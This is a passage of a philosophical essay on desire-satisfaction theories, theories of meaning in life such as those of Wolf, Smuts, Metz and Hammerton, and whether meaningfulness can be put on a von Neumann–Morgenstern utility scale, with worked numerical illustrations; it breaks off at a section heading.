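*The Desire Machine* describes a more direct problem for theories that count satisfied desires. The experience machine changes your experiences so that they seem to fit your desires, while the desire machine performs minor surgery that changes your desires to fit the world. When you come out, you want everything that actually happens. You live in the real world, you aren't deceived, and none of your desires is ever frustrated, but you have no reason to do anything and sink into lethargy. These theories imply that you have never been better off.

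The desire machine goes further than Parfit's addictive drug, which creates only one new desire. It also leads to a version of hedonium for desire theories. Someone who wanted to maximise the number of satisfied desires could build vast numbers of simple minds, each wanting only for a certain rock to stay where it is. As with pleasure, a designer can produce satisfied desires without producing the kind of life that made the theory attractive.

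One response is to judge a change of desires by the desires you have beforehand. Most people today don't want to become permanently content with whatever happens, so by this standard they should stay out of the machine. But a child who wants to be an astronaut would then have a reason never to outgrow that desire, since losing it would make her less likely to become one. Judging by the desires you have afterwards avoids this problem, but it favours whichever desires are easiest to satisfy, and the easiest are desires for the world to be as it already is.

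A subtler response allows changes to your desires only if they make your desires fit together better. For example, you shouldn't want both a thing and its opposite, and if you want an end you should want the means to it. The desire machine changes you too abruptly to count as making your earlier desires more coherent. But growing from a five-year-old into an adult is also too abrupt a change, and nobody regards that as a mistake. Someone with no desires would also be perfectly coherent. Even if coherence shows that you shouldn't enter the machine, it doesn't show that you would be worse off inside, because more of your desires would still come true.

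*The Desire Machine* ends by proposing that desires, like fears, can fit their objects or fail to. Fear fits things that could harm you, and desire fits things worth wanting. A satisfied desire then adds to your well-being in proportion to how well it fits. Suppose someone satisfies 60 desires with an average fit of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of 48. The machine raises the number of satisfied desires to 100, but because she now also wants every injustice and disaster that occurs, the average fit falls to 0.3 and her total drops to 30.

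The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has tested the intuition behind them the way Weijers and others tested Nozick's. People might recoil from the desire machine because of the surgery, or because the description includes lethargy, which most of them would expect to be unpleasant. Some religious and Stoic traditions have also recommended wanting whatever happens. But if the proposal is right, a desire theorist needs an account of what is worth wanting that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Anyone with such an account could judge life in the experience machine without asking people whether they would plug in.

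## What makes a life meaningful, and how that differs from a life going well

People who refuse the experience machine, or who dislike the idea of a universe of hedonium, often say that life in either would be meaningless. Whether they are right depends on what makes a life meaningful. Most philosophers who write about meaning think that lives can have more or less of it and that it is worth having for its own sake, but they disagree about where it comes from. On subjective theories, it comes from a person's attachment to what they do, or the fulfilment they find in it. On objective theories, it comes from worthwhile achievements or contributions, however the person feels about them. Hybrid theories require both.

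Someone whose life is going very well can still doubt that it has meaning. Kauppinen (2015), in *Meaningfulness*, starts with Levin in Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, who is healthy, wealthy and happily married, but who can't see the point of living since his brother's death and hides a rope so that he won't hang himself. Kauppinen suggests that finding your life meaningful consists of feelings such as pride in what you have done, excitement about what you are doing and hope for the future. On his account, a life *is* meaningful if these feelings fit it and it also merits other people's admiration. A life can therefore feel meaningful without being so, because someone can be proud of a thing that doesn't deserve it, such as a seven-foot tower of beer cans.

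This still leaves open what deserves pride. The theories differ on a Sisyphus who loves his pointless task, a great benefactor who is miserable, and the mind that feels only bliss and does nothing.

### A Sisyphus who loves his task

In Greek myth, Sisyphus has to push a rock up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. The philosopher Richard Taylor asked what would have to change for his life to have meaning. Smuts (2013), in *The Good Cause Account of the Meaning of Life*, describes the two remedies Taylor considered. Sisyphus could get his rocks over the top and build a glorious cathedral from them, or the gods could make him want nothing except to roll stones. Taylor thought the first remedy would not help the rest of us, because almost nothing people make lasts. He therefore chose the second, which would leave Sisyphus's days exactly as before but make him fulfilled.

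Taylor's argument against the cathedral is weak because, as Smuts points out, a hot meal does a hungry person good even if they are hungry again the next day. But Taylor's conclusion might still be right. Harry Frankfurt similarly held that devoting yourself to what you love is enough to make your life meaningful, whatever you love.

If fulfilment is all that matters for meaning, the miserable benefactor's life has none, however many people she saves. The blissful mind's life is as meaningful as a life can be, as long as it feels fulfilled, and a universe of hedonium would be full of meaning. Frankfurt's version also requires devotion to something, which a mind that does nothing can hardly have. But a designer could give the mind one trivial task and make it love that task, as the gods do for Taylor's Sisyphus. Anyone who thinks hedonium lacks meaning therefore has to reject subjective theories.

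There are good reasons to reject views that equate meaning with fulfilment. A person might find fulfilment in copying out *War and Peace* by hand, or in keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on their head, and most of us would feel sorry for them. Smuts adds that, on these views, someone who spends their life curing cancer in the experience machine would have a more meaningful life than a real cancer researcher if they felt more fulfilled, even though they cured no real patients. People can also underestimate their lives. In the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, George Bailey is close to suicide because his family's bank is about to fail, until an angel shows him how much worse off his town would be if he had never been born. George seems to have been wrong about his life, which would be impossible if meaning were simply fulfilment.

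Taylor might reply that Sisyphus's life has meaning *for Sisyphus*. Kauppinen thinks this changes the subject, because everyone agrees that Sisyphus finds his life meaningful, and the question was whether he is right. A subjectivist may doubt that anything is objectively worth doing, in which case there is nothing for Sisyphus to be right about. But Kauppinen points out that someone with this doubt could just as well conclude that no life is meaningful.

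### Love of something worth loving

The best-known hybrid theory comes from Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007). *Susan Wolf on Meaning in Life* (2016) quotes her slogan that meaning "arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to love or be gripped by what they do, it has to be worth doing for reasons beyond their own enjoyment, and they have to succeed at it. Wolf's examples of worthwhile projects include personal relationships, art and conserving nature.

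Wolf's theory explains why neither the happy Sisyphus nor the blissful mind has a meaningful life. Both feel attraction, but not to anything that merits it. The miserable benefactor is a harder case, because Wolf writes that it is unclear whether valuable work adds any meaning to people's lives if they get no fulfilment from it. Her examples are an alienated housewife, a conscripted soldier and an assembly-line worker.

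Kauppinen tests whether meaning requires fulfilment by imagining a Gandhi who was bored by the struggle for Indian independence. If this Gandhi still aimed at independence, used his abilities to the full and succeeded, it would be fitting to admire him, and fitting for him to feel fulfilled even if he didn't. Kauppinen suspects that the housewife and the soldier have less meaningful lives because they pursue their goals half-heartedly, not because they are unfulfilled. He concludes that a meaningful life requires pursuing valuable goals but doesn't require enjoying the pursuit. Smuts makes a similar point with George Bailey, who would have died in despair if the angel had never come, but would have done just as much good.

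Wolf's example of an accidental benefactor shows why meaning still seems to require some link with the person's mind. Suppose Sisyphus's rock, without his knowing it, scares off vultures that would otherwise terrorise a nearby village. Wolf doesn't think this makes his life meaningful, and Kauppinen's theory explains why: protecting the village was never Sisyphus's goal. Smuts disagrees. He thinks a life is meaningful to the extent that the person is causally responsible for good, whether or not they intended it or ever find out about it. He even allows that an ape could have a meaningful life if researchers used it to make a serum that saved hundreds of people. He explains our reluctance to call Sisyphus's life meaningful by pointing out that a life can be meaningful without being worth living, and that Sisyphus would probably rather not have been born.

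The theories so far, along with one that counts only benefits to other people, give these verdicts:

| Source of meaning | Sisyphus loves his useless task | Miserable great benefactor | Blissful mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilment | Much | None | Much, if it feels fulfilled |
| Fulfilment from worthwhile projects | None | Little or none | None |
| Success in pursuing valuable goals | None | Much | None |
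| Good the person causes | None | Much | None, unless it causes some good |
| Net benefit to others | None | Much | None, unless others benefit from it |

Most of these theories support the complaint about the blissful mind, but for different reasons, and a designer could address some of those reasons much more easily than others.

### Making other people better off

The theories most like utilitarianism measure a life's meaning by how much good it does. *Utilitarianism and the Meaning of Life* (Metz 2003) states one such theory, in which only the well-being a person adds to the world makes her life significant. Metz quotes G. E. Moore, who suspected that people asking about the meaning of life often wanted to know only "What is the use of a man's life?" Moore answered that a life is of use if the person's actions and experiences make the universe contain more intrinsic value than it otherwise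 would.

Moore mentions experiences, so if pleasure has any intrinsic value, the blissful mind's own experience makes the universe better and its life is of use. Ben Bramble's theory seems to have the same result. In *Consequentialism about Meaning in Life* (2015), he defends the view that a life as a whole was meaningful if and only if the person's existence made the world better in some way. On both views, each tiny mind in a universe of hedonium could have a meaningful life just by feeling good.

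One way to avoid this is to exclude benefits to yourself. Metz argues that promoting your own welfare doesn't make your life more meaningful, however you define welfare. He also finds problems with counting only benefits to others. On that view, letting people humiliate you would make your life meaningful if they enjoyed it enough, and making great art would add no meaning unless somebody benefited.

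In his doctoral thesis, *Asymmetric Welfarism about Meaning in Life*, Chad Stevenson argues that a life gains meaning by promoting or protecting the well-being of others and loses it by reducing their well-being. The net balance determines how meaningful the life is. If a doctor adds 500 units to her patients' well-being and takes 50 from her neglected family's, her life has 450 units of meaning, whether or not she enjoyed her work. In *Consequentialism, Welfarism, and Meaning in Life*, Stevenson (2024) holds that only promoting or protecting the well-being of others gives a life meaning.

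This theory seems to make meaning measurable, at least if we can already measure well-being. It also implies that the isolated blissful minds in hedonium have meaningless lives, because none of them benefits any of the others. But if two such minds each produce 100 units of pleasure for themselves, and we cross the wires so that each produces the other's pleasure instead, each life now has 100 units of meaning, although neither mind notices any change. Hardly anyone who thought that meaning was missing would be satisfied with this. They might want the minds to care about each other, or to know that they were helping, but then meaning depends on more than benefit to others.

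The theory also implies that whoever makes the hedonium could have the most meaningful life anyone has ever lived, if hedonism about well-being is true and creating a blissful mind counts as benefiting it. Stevenson discusses a related objection adapted from Nozick's utility monster, an imagined creature that gets far more well-being from any resource than anyone else does. Someone who took 100,000 units of well-being from other people to give the monster a million would produce a net gain of 900,000. Stevenson argues that this and the other standard objections fail. Someone who finds the example absurd could also reject hedonism and keep the theory of meaning, since the monster might gain much less on a different account of well-being.

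In his later book *Meaning in Life*, Metz objects to all theories that measure meaning by good consequences. In *Meaning in Consequences*, Wells (2015) replies to three of Metz's arguments.

Metz argues first that meaning depends on the means as well as the result. Nozick's result machine would bring about anything at the press of a button. If one person uses it to save a poor community and another saves a similar community through years of hard work, the second person's life seems to gain more meaning, even though the result is the same. Wells answers that the hard work can make the result itself more valuable. If saving a community is worth 100, saving it through hard work might be worth 120. He borrows Moore's principle that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts.

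Metz also thinks it matters who gets the benefit. He imagines a couple who work out that they will produce more good in the long run if the wife stays at home and supports her husband's career. He finds it hard to believe that doing so would make her life more meaningful. Wells shares the intuition but suspects that it comes partly from dislike of traditional gender roles, because it weakens when he imagines two teammates instead. He adds that if the intuition persists, a consequentialist can say that some distributions of goods are better than others with the same total.

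Metz thinks that a Mother Teresa who was alienated from her work would have had a less meaningful life than one who identified with it, even if both helped equally many people. Wells replies that the world may be better when people appreciate the good they do, perhaps because it is better to have true beliefs about the worth of one's actions.

Wells recognises a problem with these replies. If a consequentialist can add value to an outcome whenever a critic finds a counterexample, the approach can fit any set of verdicts, so no counterexample could refute it. He suggests instead judging theories by how well they explain their verdicts. Adding 20 points for hard work explains very little by that standard, because anyone who wonders why effort matters to meaning will also wonder why it makes the result better.

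Stevenson's theory, by contrast, can't add 20 points for hard work, because the work doesn't make the members of the community any better off. If both communities benefit equally, then on his theory the person who pressed the button and the person who worked for years gain the same amount of meaning. Stevenson argues that many intuitions against his theory are about something else, such as fulfilment, purpose, significance or morality. That may be true of some of them, but the intuition about hard work seems to be about meaning if any intuition is.

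Metz's own theory, as Kauppinen describes it, is that meaning comes from directing one's reason towards the fundamental conditions of human existence, for example by pursuing justice, making scientific discoveries or creating art about experiences that shape much of human life. This clearly excludes the blissful mind and the person who presses the button. But Kauppinen doubts that meaning depends on engaging with something fundamental, because composing a beautiful piece of music seems to add meaning to a life even if the music represents nothing fundamental.

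### How much of the good is yours?

Even if meaning depends on how much good a person does, there are two ways to measure that good. Suppose that a surgeon saves 100 people and that, if she had never lived, a colleague would have saved 95 of them. Smuts counts all 100 people she caused to survive, whereas on a theory like Moore's, she gets credit for only the five who would otherwise have died.

Smuts defends his choice with an extreme example. In it, another Nazi would have carried out the same genocide just as effectively if Hitler had never existed, and Hitler once gave a hot meal to a hungry child whom nobody else would have fed. The meal is then the only difference Hitler's life made, so a theory that counts only the difference a life makes implies that his life was meaningful. Smuts thinks this is absurd, and he seems right.

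Counting what people cause has problems too. If it takes two people to carry an injured climber down a mountain, giving both of them full credit makes the total meaning in their lives twice the good they did. Splitting the credit keeps the total right, but then each carrier's life would have been more meaningful if she had been strong enough to carry the climber alone, although the climber would have been no better off. A utilitarian deciding what to do can avoid this problem by comparing whole outcomes, but scoring each life requires dividing each outcome among the people who brought it about.

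Adding up the value in a life also leaves out how its parts fit together. Kauppinen's example is someone who repeatedly rescues drug addicts in crisis. Each rescue is valuable, but he thinks a life is more meaningful if its later activities build on earlier ones, as when someone learns from one project to choose better goals for the next or to pursue them more skilfully. If he is right, two people could do the same amount of good in a different order, and one could have a more meaningful life than the other. The blissful mind's life could not build like this, because every moment of it is the same.

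### Is a meaningful life better for the person living it?

Someone who thinks the blissful mind's life is meaningless might still think it is the best life for that mind. Whether they can consistently hold both views depends on whether meaning is part of well-being.

Wolf argues that meaningfulness is a separate value from well-being. A mother who stays up most of the night making her daughter a butterfly costume for Halloween does it out of love. She doesn't think losing the sleep is good for her, and she has no moral duty to do it. Wolf thinks that what people do out of love gives their lives much of their meaning. Kauppinen replies that something can be good for us even if we don't do it for that reason. A cellist who practises for hours may be thinking only of the music, but becoming an exceptional musician may still be good for her. He also points out that we want the people we care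 about to have meaningful lives for their own sake, which is how we usually treat parts of their well-being. Wolf is cautious about whether a more meaningful life is better for someone than an easier and more pleasant one, and writes that "there may be no answer to this question."

Smuts separates meaning from welfare much more sharply. He thinks how well a life goes for someone may depend only on their mental states, while its meaning depends on the good they do. Achilles knew he would die young if he fought at Troy, and he chose a short, meaningful life over a long, happy one. Smuts thinks this choice was rational even if it was bad for Achilles. On this view, people who refuse the experience machine may also be choosing meaning over their own welfare.

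Smuts also argues that people are more confident that a life in the machine would be meaningless than that it would be bad for the person. If meaning and well-being were the same concept, people should be equally confident of both. This is good evidence that people have two concepts, but the concepts might still refer to the same thing. For example, someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O can be sure that a glass contains water but unsure whether it contains H₂O.

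In *Welfare, Meaning, and Worth*, Smuts (2016) adds a third kind of value, how worthwhile a life is overall. It depends on a list of objective goods that includes pleasure, meaning, knowledge and loving relationships. According to Andrew Moore's review of the book, Smuts tests whether a life is worth living by asking whether a benevolent caretaker would allow it. The caretaker might well allow the blissful mind's life, which contains so much pleasure and no suffering. But that life would have only one of the goods on the list, so a hedonist about well-being could think that nothing is better for the mind and still prefer a universe with more of the other goods.

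Hammerton rejects this division in *Well-Being and Meaning in Life* because scientists would seem to harm you if they secretly connected you to an experience machine. This case is much like that of Molly and Polly, so a hedonist who has an answer to that case can give the same answer here.

Hammerton has a more general worry, which is that meaning may just be well-being under another name. Theories of both come in subjective, objective and hybrid versions, and the objective ones list the same goods, such as knowledge, love and achievement. The simplest explanation would be that philosophers have been writing about one thing twice. He considers several attempts to tell them apart and finds that none works:

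- Metz points out that pleasure is good for people but doesn't make their lives meaningful. If one of two people who spend their lives watching bad sitcoms enjoys them slightly more, her life goes slightly better but is no more meaningful. Hammerton answers that meaning could still be the same thing as the rest of well-being.
- Metz also thinks that a patriot who dies for her country gains meaning but not well-being. Hammerton answers that if she cared more about independence than about anything a longer life could offer, a desire theory implies that her death was good for her.
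- Vincent van Gogh's fame came after he died, and Metz thinks it added meaning to his life without making it better for him. But if Van Gogh wanted people to appreciate his paintings, a desire theory can count his later fame as good for him too.

These answers show that *some* theory of well-being can include each good, but not that the correct theory does. A hedonist would deny that anything after Van Gogh's death could be good for him, and could therefore keep meaning separate from well-being. Hammerton's challenge is therefore most serious for people who already think that things other than pleasure are good for us. He notes that doing good can count as an achievement, and some philosophers think well-being consists of worthwhile achievements, so even theories based on good consequences may not escape the challenge. But causing a benefit by accident isn't much of an achievement. The example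 of Sisyphus and the vultures may show more clearly than the patriot example that meaning and well-being are different, but only to those who agree with Smuts that scaring the vultures away gives Sisyphus's life meaning.

### The same goods, added up differently

Hammerton thinks meaning and well-being depend on the same goods but in different ways. He adopts the philosopher Thomas Hurka's idea that a life goes better if its goods are balanced. But he thinks meaning depends only on the total amount of these goods, because balance doesn't affect how large a mark a life leaves on the world.

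Hammerton, in *The Good Life Paradox*, compares a life devoted entirely to intellectual achievement, with 100 units of good, to a balanced life of knowledge, relationships, art and moral growth, with 98. He thinks the first is more meaningful and the second is better for the person living it. A simple formula reproduces these verdicts. Let well-being be T − d²/1,000, where T is the total good and d is the difference between the largest and smallest of the four goods. Because d is squared, each further step away from balance lowers well-being by more than the last, as Hammerton suggests it should.

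| Life | Total good (meaning) | Gap between goods (d) | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units of one good | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 24.5 units of each of four goods | 98 | 0 | 98 |

Charles Darwin seems to fit the pattern. He gave so much of himself to science that he lost his taste for poetry, and he told one of his daughters that he regretted it. Hammerton thinks Darwin may have been right to regret it for his own sake, but that his admirers are still right to find his life exceptionally meaningful. Hammerton says something similar about Parfit, who gave up his other interests and almost all his holidays to do philosophy.

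Still, these lives may not show that balance matters in itself. A life with friends, art and a job is usually more enjoyable than one with only a job. Each good may also have diminishing returns. If so, a balanced life could contain more good for the person, and the claim that it contains two units less would be mistaken.

Hammerton's theory also has an odd result for the blissful mind. If pleasure is one of the goods that give a life meaning, then a mind with 1,000 units of pleasure and nothing else has 1,000 units of meaning, ten times as much as the great intellectual. Its well-being, by the formula above, is 1,000 − 1,000²/1,000 = 0. Hedonium would be extraordinarily meaningful but no good for the minds in it, the reverse of what almost everyone thinks. The zero comes from a formula chosen for illustration, but any theory that measures meaning by the total alone will give the mind a very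 meaningful life. Hammerton could avoid this by saying that pleasure contributes only to well-being, as Metz does, but then meaning and well-being would differ partly in which goods count towards them.

### Why so many theories seem to miss the target

Critics of a theory of meaning in life often say that it is really a theory of something else. They say that subjectivists have described happiness or authenticity, and that objectivists have described excellence or significance. Stevenson likewise says that rival theories are about fulfilment or purpose. In an essay in *Philosophy and Meaning in Life Vol.4* (2022), edited by Masahiro Morioka, Cheshire Calhoun asks why this objection is so much more common here than in ethics, where Kantians and utilitarians disagree deeply but rarely deny that they are discussing the same subject.

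Part of Calhoun's answer is that ethicists can test theories against many cases on which almost everyone agrees, while theorists of meaning have only a few extreme ones, such as Einstein and people who count blades of grass. Even these may favour one side. Choosing Einstein as a model suggests that meaning is about making a great contribution, but when the Pew Research Center asked Americans what makes their lives meaningful, they mentioned family most often. Moral judgements also have to be justifiable to other people, because we use them to make demands on one another. It is much less clear whether the meaning of your life has to be justifiable to others, to you or to both. Calhoun thinks objective, subjective and hybrid theories correspond to these three answers.

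She proposes that "meaningful" refers to whatever solves the problem of finding something to say in favour of having a life at all, or of having one with these particular contents. The problem takes several forms. Someone might ask what justifies the luck of having been born, what will still matter after they die, whether they have used their limited time well, how the different parts of their life fit together, or whether other people could make sense of what they do. A theory may answer one of these questions well but not help with another, and its critics then conclude that it isn't about meaning.

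Calhoun's proposal explains the confusion, but it may be too broad. A hedonist could say that the blissful mind's life was wonderfully pleasant, and that seems to answer at least one of these questions. Hedonism would then count as a theory of meaning as well as of well-being, and critics would have to argue that pleasure is a poor answer rather than that hedonium leaves meaning out. That may be a more accurate objection anyway, because critics would then have to say which question pleasure fails to answer, and to whom.

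Anyone who wants to measure meaning has to decide, before collecting any data, whether to measure contribution or fulfilment. In *It's a Wonderful Life*, George Bailey has done a great deal of good, but on the night he meets the angel he feels that his life has been worthless. He would score high on contribution and low on fulfilment, and both scores could be accurate. Averaging them would give a middling score, from which no one could tell whether his town was better off because of him or whether he could see any point in going on.

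## Whether meaningfulness can be put on a utility scale

Economists measure how much people want something by finding out what they will give up for it. People give up money, comfort and safety for meaning, so the same method might produce a scale of meaningfulness. The method can only work if people's choices about meaning are consistent enough for numbers to represent them. Even then, the numbers might measure how much people want meaning rather than how meaningful their lives are.

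### How choices become numbers

A ranking of lives reveals which one a person prefers, but not by how much. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to learn more from choices between gambles. They proved that if someone's preferences meet four conditions, we can assign numbers to the options so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. In their usual modern form, the conditions are:

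- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Continuity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that they like exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a gamble with some chance of A to an otherwise identical gamble with the same chance of B.

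Suppose Ana is considering three lives. In A she makes important scientific discoveries, in B she has a comfortable job in her family's firm, and in C she does dull, useless work. An interviewer offers her a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives her A with some probability and C otherwise. The interviewer varies the probability until Ana has no preference between the two. If that happens at a 70% chance of A, and we score C at 0 and A at 1, then B must score 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Economists call this procedure the standard gamble.

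The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. We could instead score C at 20 and A at 120, and B would then score 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90. On both scales, the step from C to B is seven-thirds the size of the step from B to A. But B's score is 70% of A's on the first scale and 75% on the second, so that percentage depends on which scale we chose. This is an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, on which we can compare differences but can't call one life twice as good as another.

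Ana's answers might also not fit any such scale. Suppose she is indifferent between a fourth life, D, and an even chance of A or C, so D scores 0.5. She should then be indifferent between B and a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of D, because 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If she is instead indifferent only when the chance of A is 60%, no single set of numbers fits her choices.

This procedure doesn't refer to pleasure. Ana might score B at 0.7 because she would enjoy the job, because she thinks the firm does useful work, or because she promised her mother. The score also depends on her attitude to risk. If she hates gambling, she will demand a higher chance of A before she gives up B, which raises B's score even though B is the same.

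Health economists already use standard gambles to score states of health, as van der Deijl (2017) mentions in *The Measurement of Wellbeing in Economics*. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) applied expected utility to ratings of whole lives in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*. They asked a representative sample of 300 people in the UK to choose between uncertain levels of life satisfaction for themselves and others, and estimated a utility function for each person. They also tested whether their results changed when they allowed for people giving small probabilities too much weight. The way people weight probabilities affects any scale based on gambles. If Ana treats a 70% chance as though it were 60%, B should score 0.6 rather than 0.7.

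The same mathematics works if we replace "prefers" with "is better than". Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of future value this way in their Forethought essay. They count a near-best future as more than twice as good as another future if a 50-50 gamble between the near-best future and early extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. Extinction is the zero point, so they can talk about ratios as well as differences. They add that some reasonable moral views don't allow quantities of value at all.

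### If no amount of pleasure can make up for lost meaning

One such view gives meaning absolute priority over pleasure, so that any loss of expected meaning, however small, outweighs any gain in pleasure. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because a dictionary orders words in the same way, looking at the second letter only when the first letters match. Consider someone who holds this view and has to choose between three lives, with made-up amounts of meaning and pleasure:

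| Life | Meaning | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 90 |
| B | 5 | 40 |
| C | 4 | 100 |

She prefers A to B, because they are equally meaningful and A is more pleasant. She prefers B to C, because C has less meaning. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B. But a gamble with probability p of A has an expected meaning of 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p, which is less than 5 unless A is certain. She would choose B even if the gamble gave a 99.9999% chance of A, and would switch to A only at 100%, so no gamble makes her indifferent.

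No number for B can represent these preferences. B's number would have to be higher than the expected score of every gamble with any chance of C. As that chance shrinks, the expected score gets as close to A's as we like, so B's number would have to be at least as high as A's. But she prefers A to B, so B's number must be lower than A's.

An ordered pair of numbers can represent her preferences. If we score each life by its meaning and then its pleasure, B is (5, 40), and we can calculate the expected pair for any gamble. She chooses the gamble with more expected meaning, and looks at expected pleasure only to break ties. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved more generally that preferences that meet the other three conditions can be represented by ordered lists of numbers.

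If meaning varies continuously, single numbers can't rank lives, let alone show how much better one is than another. Each level of meaning would need its own interval on the number line, because lives with that much meaning can contain different amounts of pleasure. These intervals couldn't overlap, and each would contain at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of meaning. That is impossible, because a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions.

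Hardly anyone's choices fit lexical priority, though, on which any loss of expected meaning outweighs any amount of pleasure. Someone who drives across town for an ice cream accepts a tiny risk of a crash that would end her life's work. Lexical priority implies that she should stay at home. She could accept that conclusion, but it is hard to believe.

People who say that no amount of pleasure could replace meaning may hold a weaker view that a single number can represent. Suppose the value of a life is m + 2p/(100 + p), where m is its meaning and p its pleasure. More pleasure always makes a life better, but never adds more than 2 points. A blissful mind with no meaning and a million units of pleasure would score just under 2, while life B scores about 5.57. A scores about 5.95 and C scores exactly 5, so someone with these values would be indifferent between B and a gamble with about a 60%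 chance of A and otherwise C. These preferences satisfy continuity, even though no amount of pleasure could make a meaningless life as good as B.

This formula still doesn't rule out a universe of hedonium. If we add up value across minds, three blissful minds together score nearly 6, which is more than one life like B. To prevent that, we would have to limit how much pleasure can add to a universe's total value, or give meaning lexical priority after all.

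### Lives that nobody can rank

The small improvement argument suggests that completeness may fail too. Many people would hesitate to rank the life of a hospice nurse who comforts thousands of dying people above or below that of a composer who writes a few great string quartets. If the two lives were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it more meaningful than the other. But most of these people would still hesitate if the nurse had comforted one more patient, so it seems that neither life is more meaningful and they aren't equal either.

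The argument is weaker than it looks, because people's hesitation about the nurse and the composer might come from ignorance. If you can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier, adding a coin to one of them won't help, but there is still a fact about which is heavier. To show that the lives are incomparable, we would need a reason to think no further information could settle the comparison. The best reason is probably that helping people and making art are such different achievements that nothing determines a precise exchange rate between them.

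Even then, we could still measure meaning roughly. Suppose we score each life for help and for art, and nothing determines the weight of help more exactly than somewhere between 40% and 60%, with art getting the rest:

| Life | Help | Art | Meaning if help counts 40% | Meaning if help counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Nurse, slightly improved | 8.5 | 2 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
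| Composer | 3 | 7 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Idler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose we call one life more meaningful than another only when it scores higher on every permissible weighting. Then neither version of the nurse's life is more or less meaningful than the composer's, but the improved version is more meaningful than the original, and all three are more meaningful than the idler's. A life's meaning would be a range of scores instead of a single number. That is enough to rank most lives above the blissful mind's, provided that pleasure doesn't count toward meaning.

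### Adding up the years

The standard gamble scores whole lives, so it doesn't require meaning to add up from one year to the next. But an economist using the scores would probably want it to add up. According to van der Deijl, health economists sometimes ask people how many years in perfect health would be as good as ten years in a worse state. If the answer is seven, each year in the worse state counts as 0.7 of a healthy year. This works only if the value of a health state is separable from the time someone spends in it.

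How much meaning one year of work has often depends on the other years. Suppose a woman needs eight years to decipher an ancient script. Seven years of work might be worth far less than seven-eighths of the whole project, and perhaps almost nothing if she leaves no notes. Asking her how many years of this work she would trade for ten years of pointless comfort wouldn't reveal how much meaning each year contains.

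A simple test shows whether yearly scores are possible. Divide a life into two halves, and suppose someone can spend each half on either medicine or gardening. Studying medicine and then practising it might be worth 10, studying medicine and then gardening 3, gardening and then trying to practise medicine without training 1, and gardening throughout 4. If each half had its own independent score, the first and last lives would together be worth as much as the middle two. But the totals are 14 and 4, because how much meaning the medical studies add depends on what comes afterwards.

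Kauppinen's view that later activities add more meaning when they build on earlier ones has the same consequence. Anyone who wants to maximise meaning may therefore have to compare complete lives instead of counting meaningful moments. Pleasure is much easier to add up, since how good an hour feels doesn't depend on what happens next year.

### Comparing one person with another

The zero and the unit of a preference scale are arbitrary, so we can't compare two people's scores without a further assumption. Van der Deijl gives the example of a policy that would raise Erik's utility from 6 to 7 and lower Sophie's from 8 to 7.5. The policy does more good than harm if a point means the same for both, but if their scales have different units, Erik's gain might be much smaller than Sophie's loss.

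One remedy is to give everyone's scale the same endpoints. The ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that health economists developed to value quality of life, covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. It assigns 0 to a life with none of these and 1 to a life with all of them in full. A researcher could similarly measure meaning on a scale from 0, for the life of Taylor's Sisyphus, to 1, for Nelson Mandela's. But Ana might care desperately about which of these lives she has, while her brother would be almost as happy with either. Scoring the gap at 1 for both hides this difference in how much they want meaning.

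If the aim is to measure how meaningful lives *are*, it doesn't matter that Ana cares more about meaning than her brother does. People often compare the meaning of different lives. They say, for example, that Mandela's life was more meaningful than a grass-counter's, and the comparison doesn't depend on how strongly either man wanted meaning. A scale of meaningfulness would have to include comparisons between people, which are a major obstacle for a scale of preferences.

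### From wanting meaning to having it

A standard gamble can at best measure how much someone wants a life. To measure how much she wants *meaning*, an interviewer could keep pleasure, health and company the same in every life and vary only its meaning. The result would still depend on her beliefs. A devoted cult member might give the highest score to a life spent polishing the leader's cars. That score could accurately measure what he wants, but it would not be evidence about whether polishing cars is meaningful.

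Treating such scores as measures of meaningfulness requires three further assumptions. The person's choices must depend only on how meaningful they think each life is, their judgements must be right, and equal differences in their scores must represent equal differences in meaningfulness.

The last assumption can fail even if the others are true. Suppose lives C, B and A contain 0, 49 and 100 units of meaning, and someone who knows this is risk-averse about meaning. If her preference for a life rises with the square root of its meaning, the three lives are worth 0, 7 and 10 to her. She is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, so B scores 0.7, although it contains only 49% as much meaning as A. Harsanyi needed the same assumption to get from preferences to well-being.

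The four conditions are difficult to apply to "is more meaningful than" instead of to preferences. A gamble between two lives isn't itself a life, so it is unclear how it could be more or less meaningful than one. We could ask which gamble an adviser who cared only about meaning would choose for a stranger, but then the adviser's attitude to risk would affect the score.

Independence is also doubtful here, because risk can be part of what makes an achievement meaningful. A rescue that could easily have failed may mean more than one that was certain to succeed. Its meaning then depends on outcomes that never happened, but the method assumes that we can score each outcome before attaching probabilities. A defender could count the risky and safe rescues as different outcomes. But the standard gamble would then require the interviewer to offer the risky rescue as a certainty, which is impossible.

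A more promising approach is to start from a theory of what makes lives meaningful. On Stevenson's theory that meaning is net benefit to others, for example, meaning could be measured without asking people to choose between gambles, but any problems with measuring well-being would also affect the scale. People's choices would still be useful evidence about which theory is right, but the theory would largely determine how to turn those choices into a measure of meaning.

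### What people give up for meaning at work

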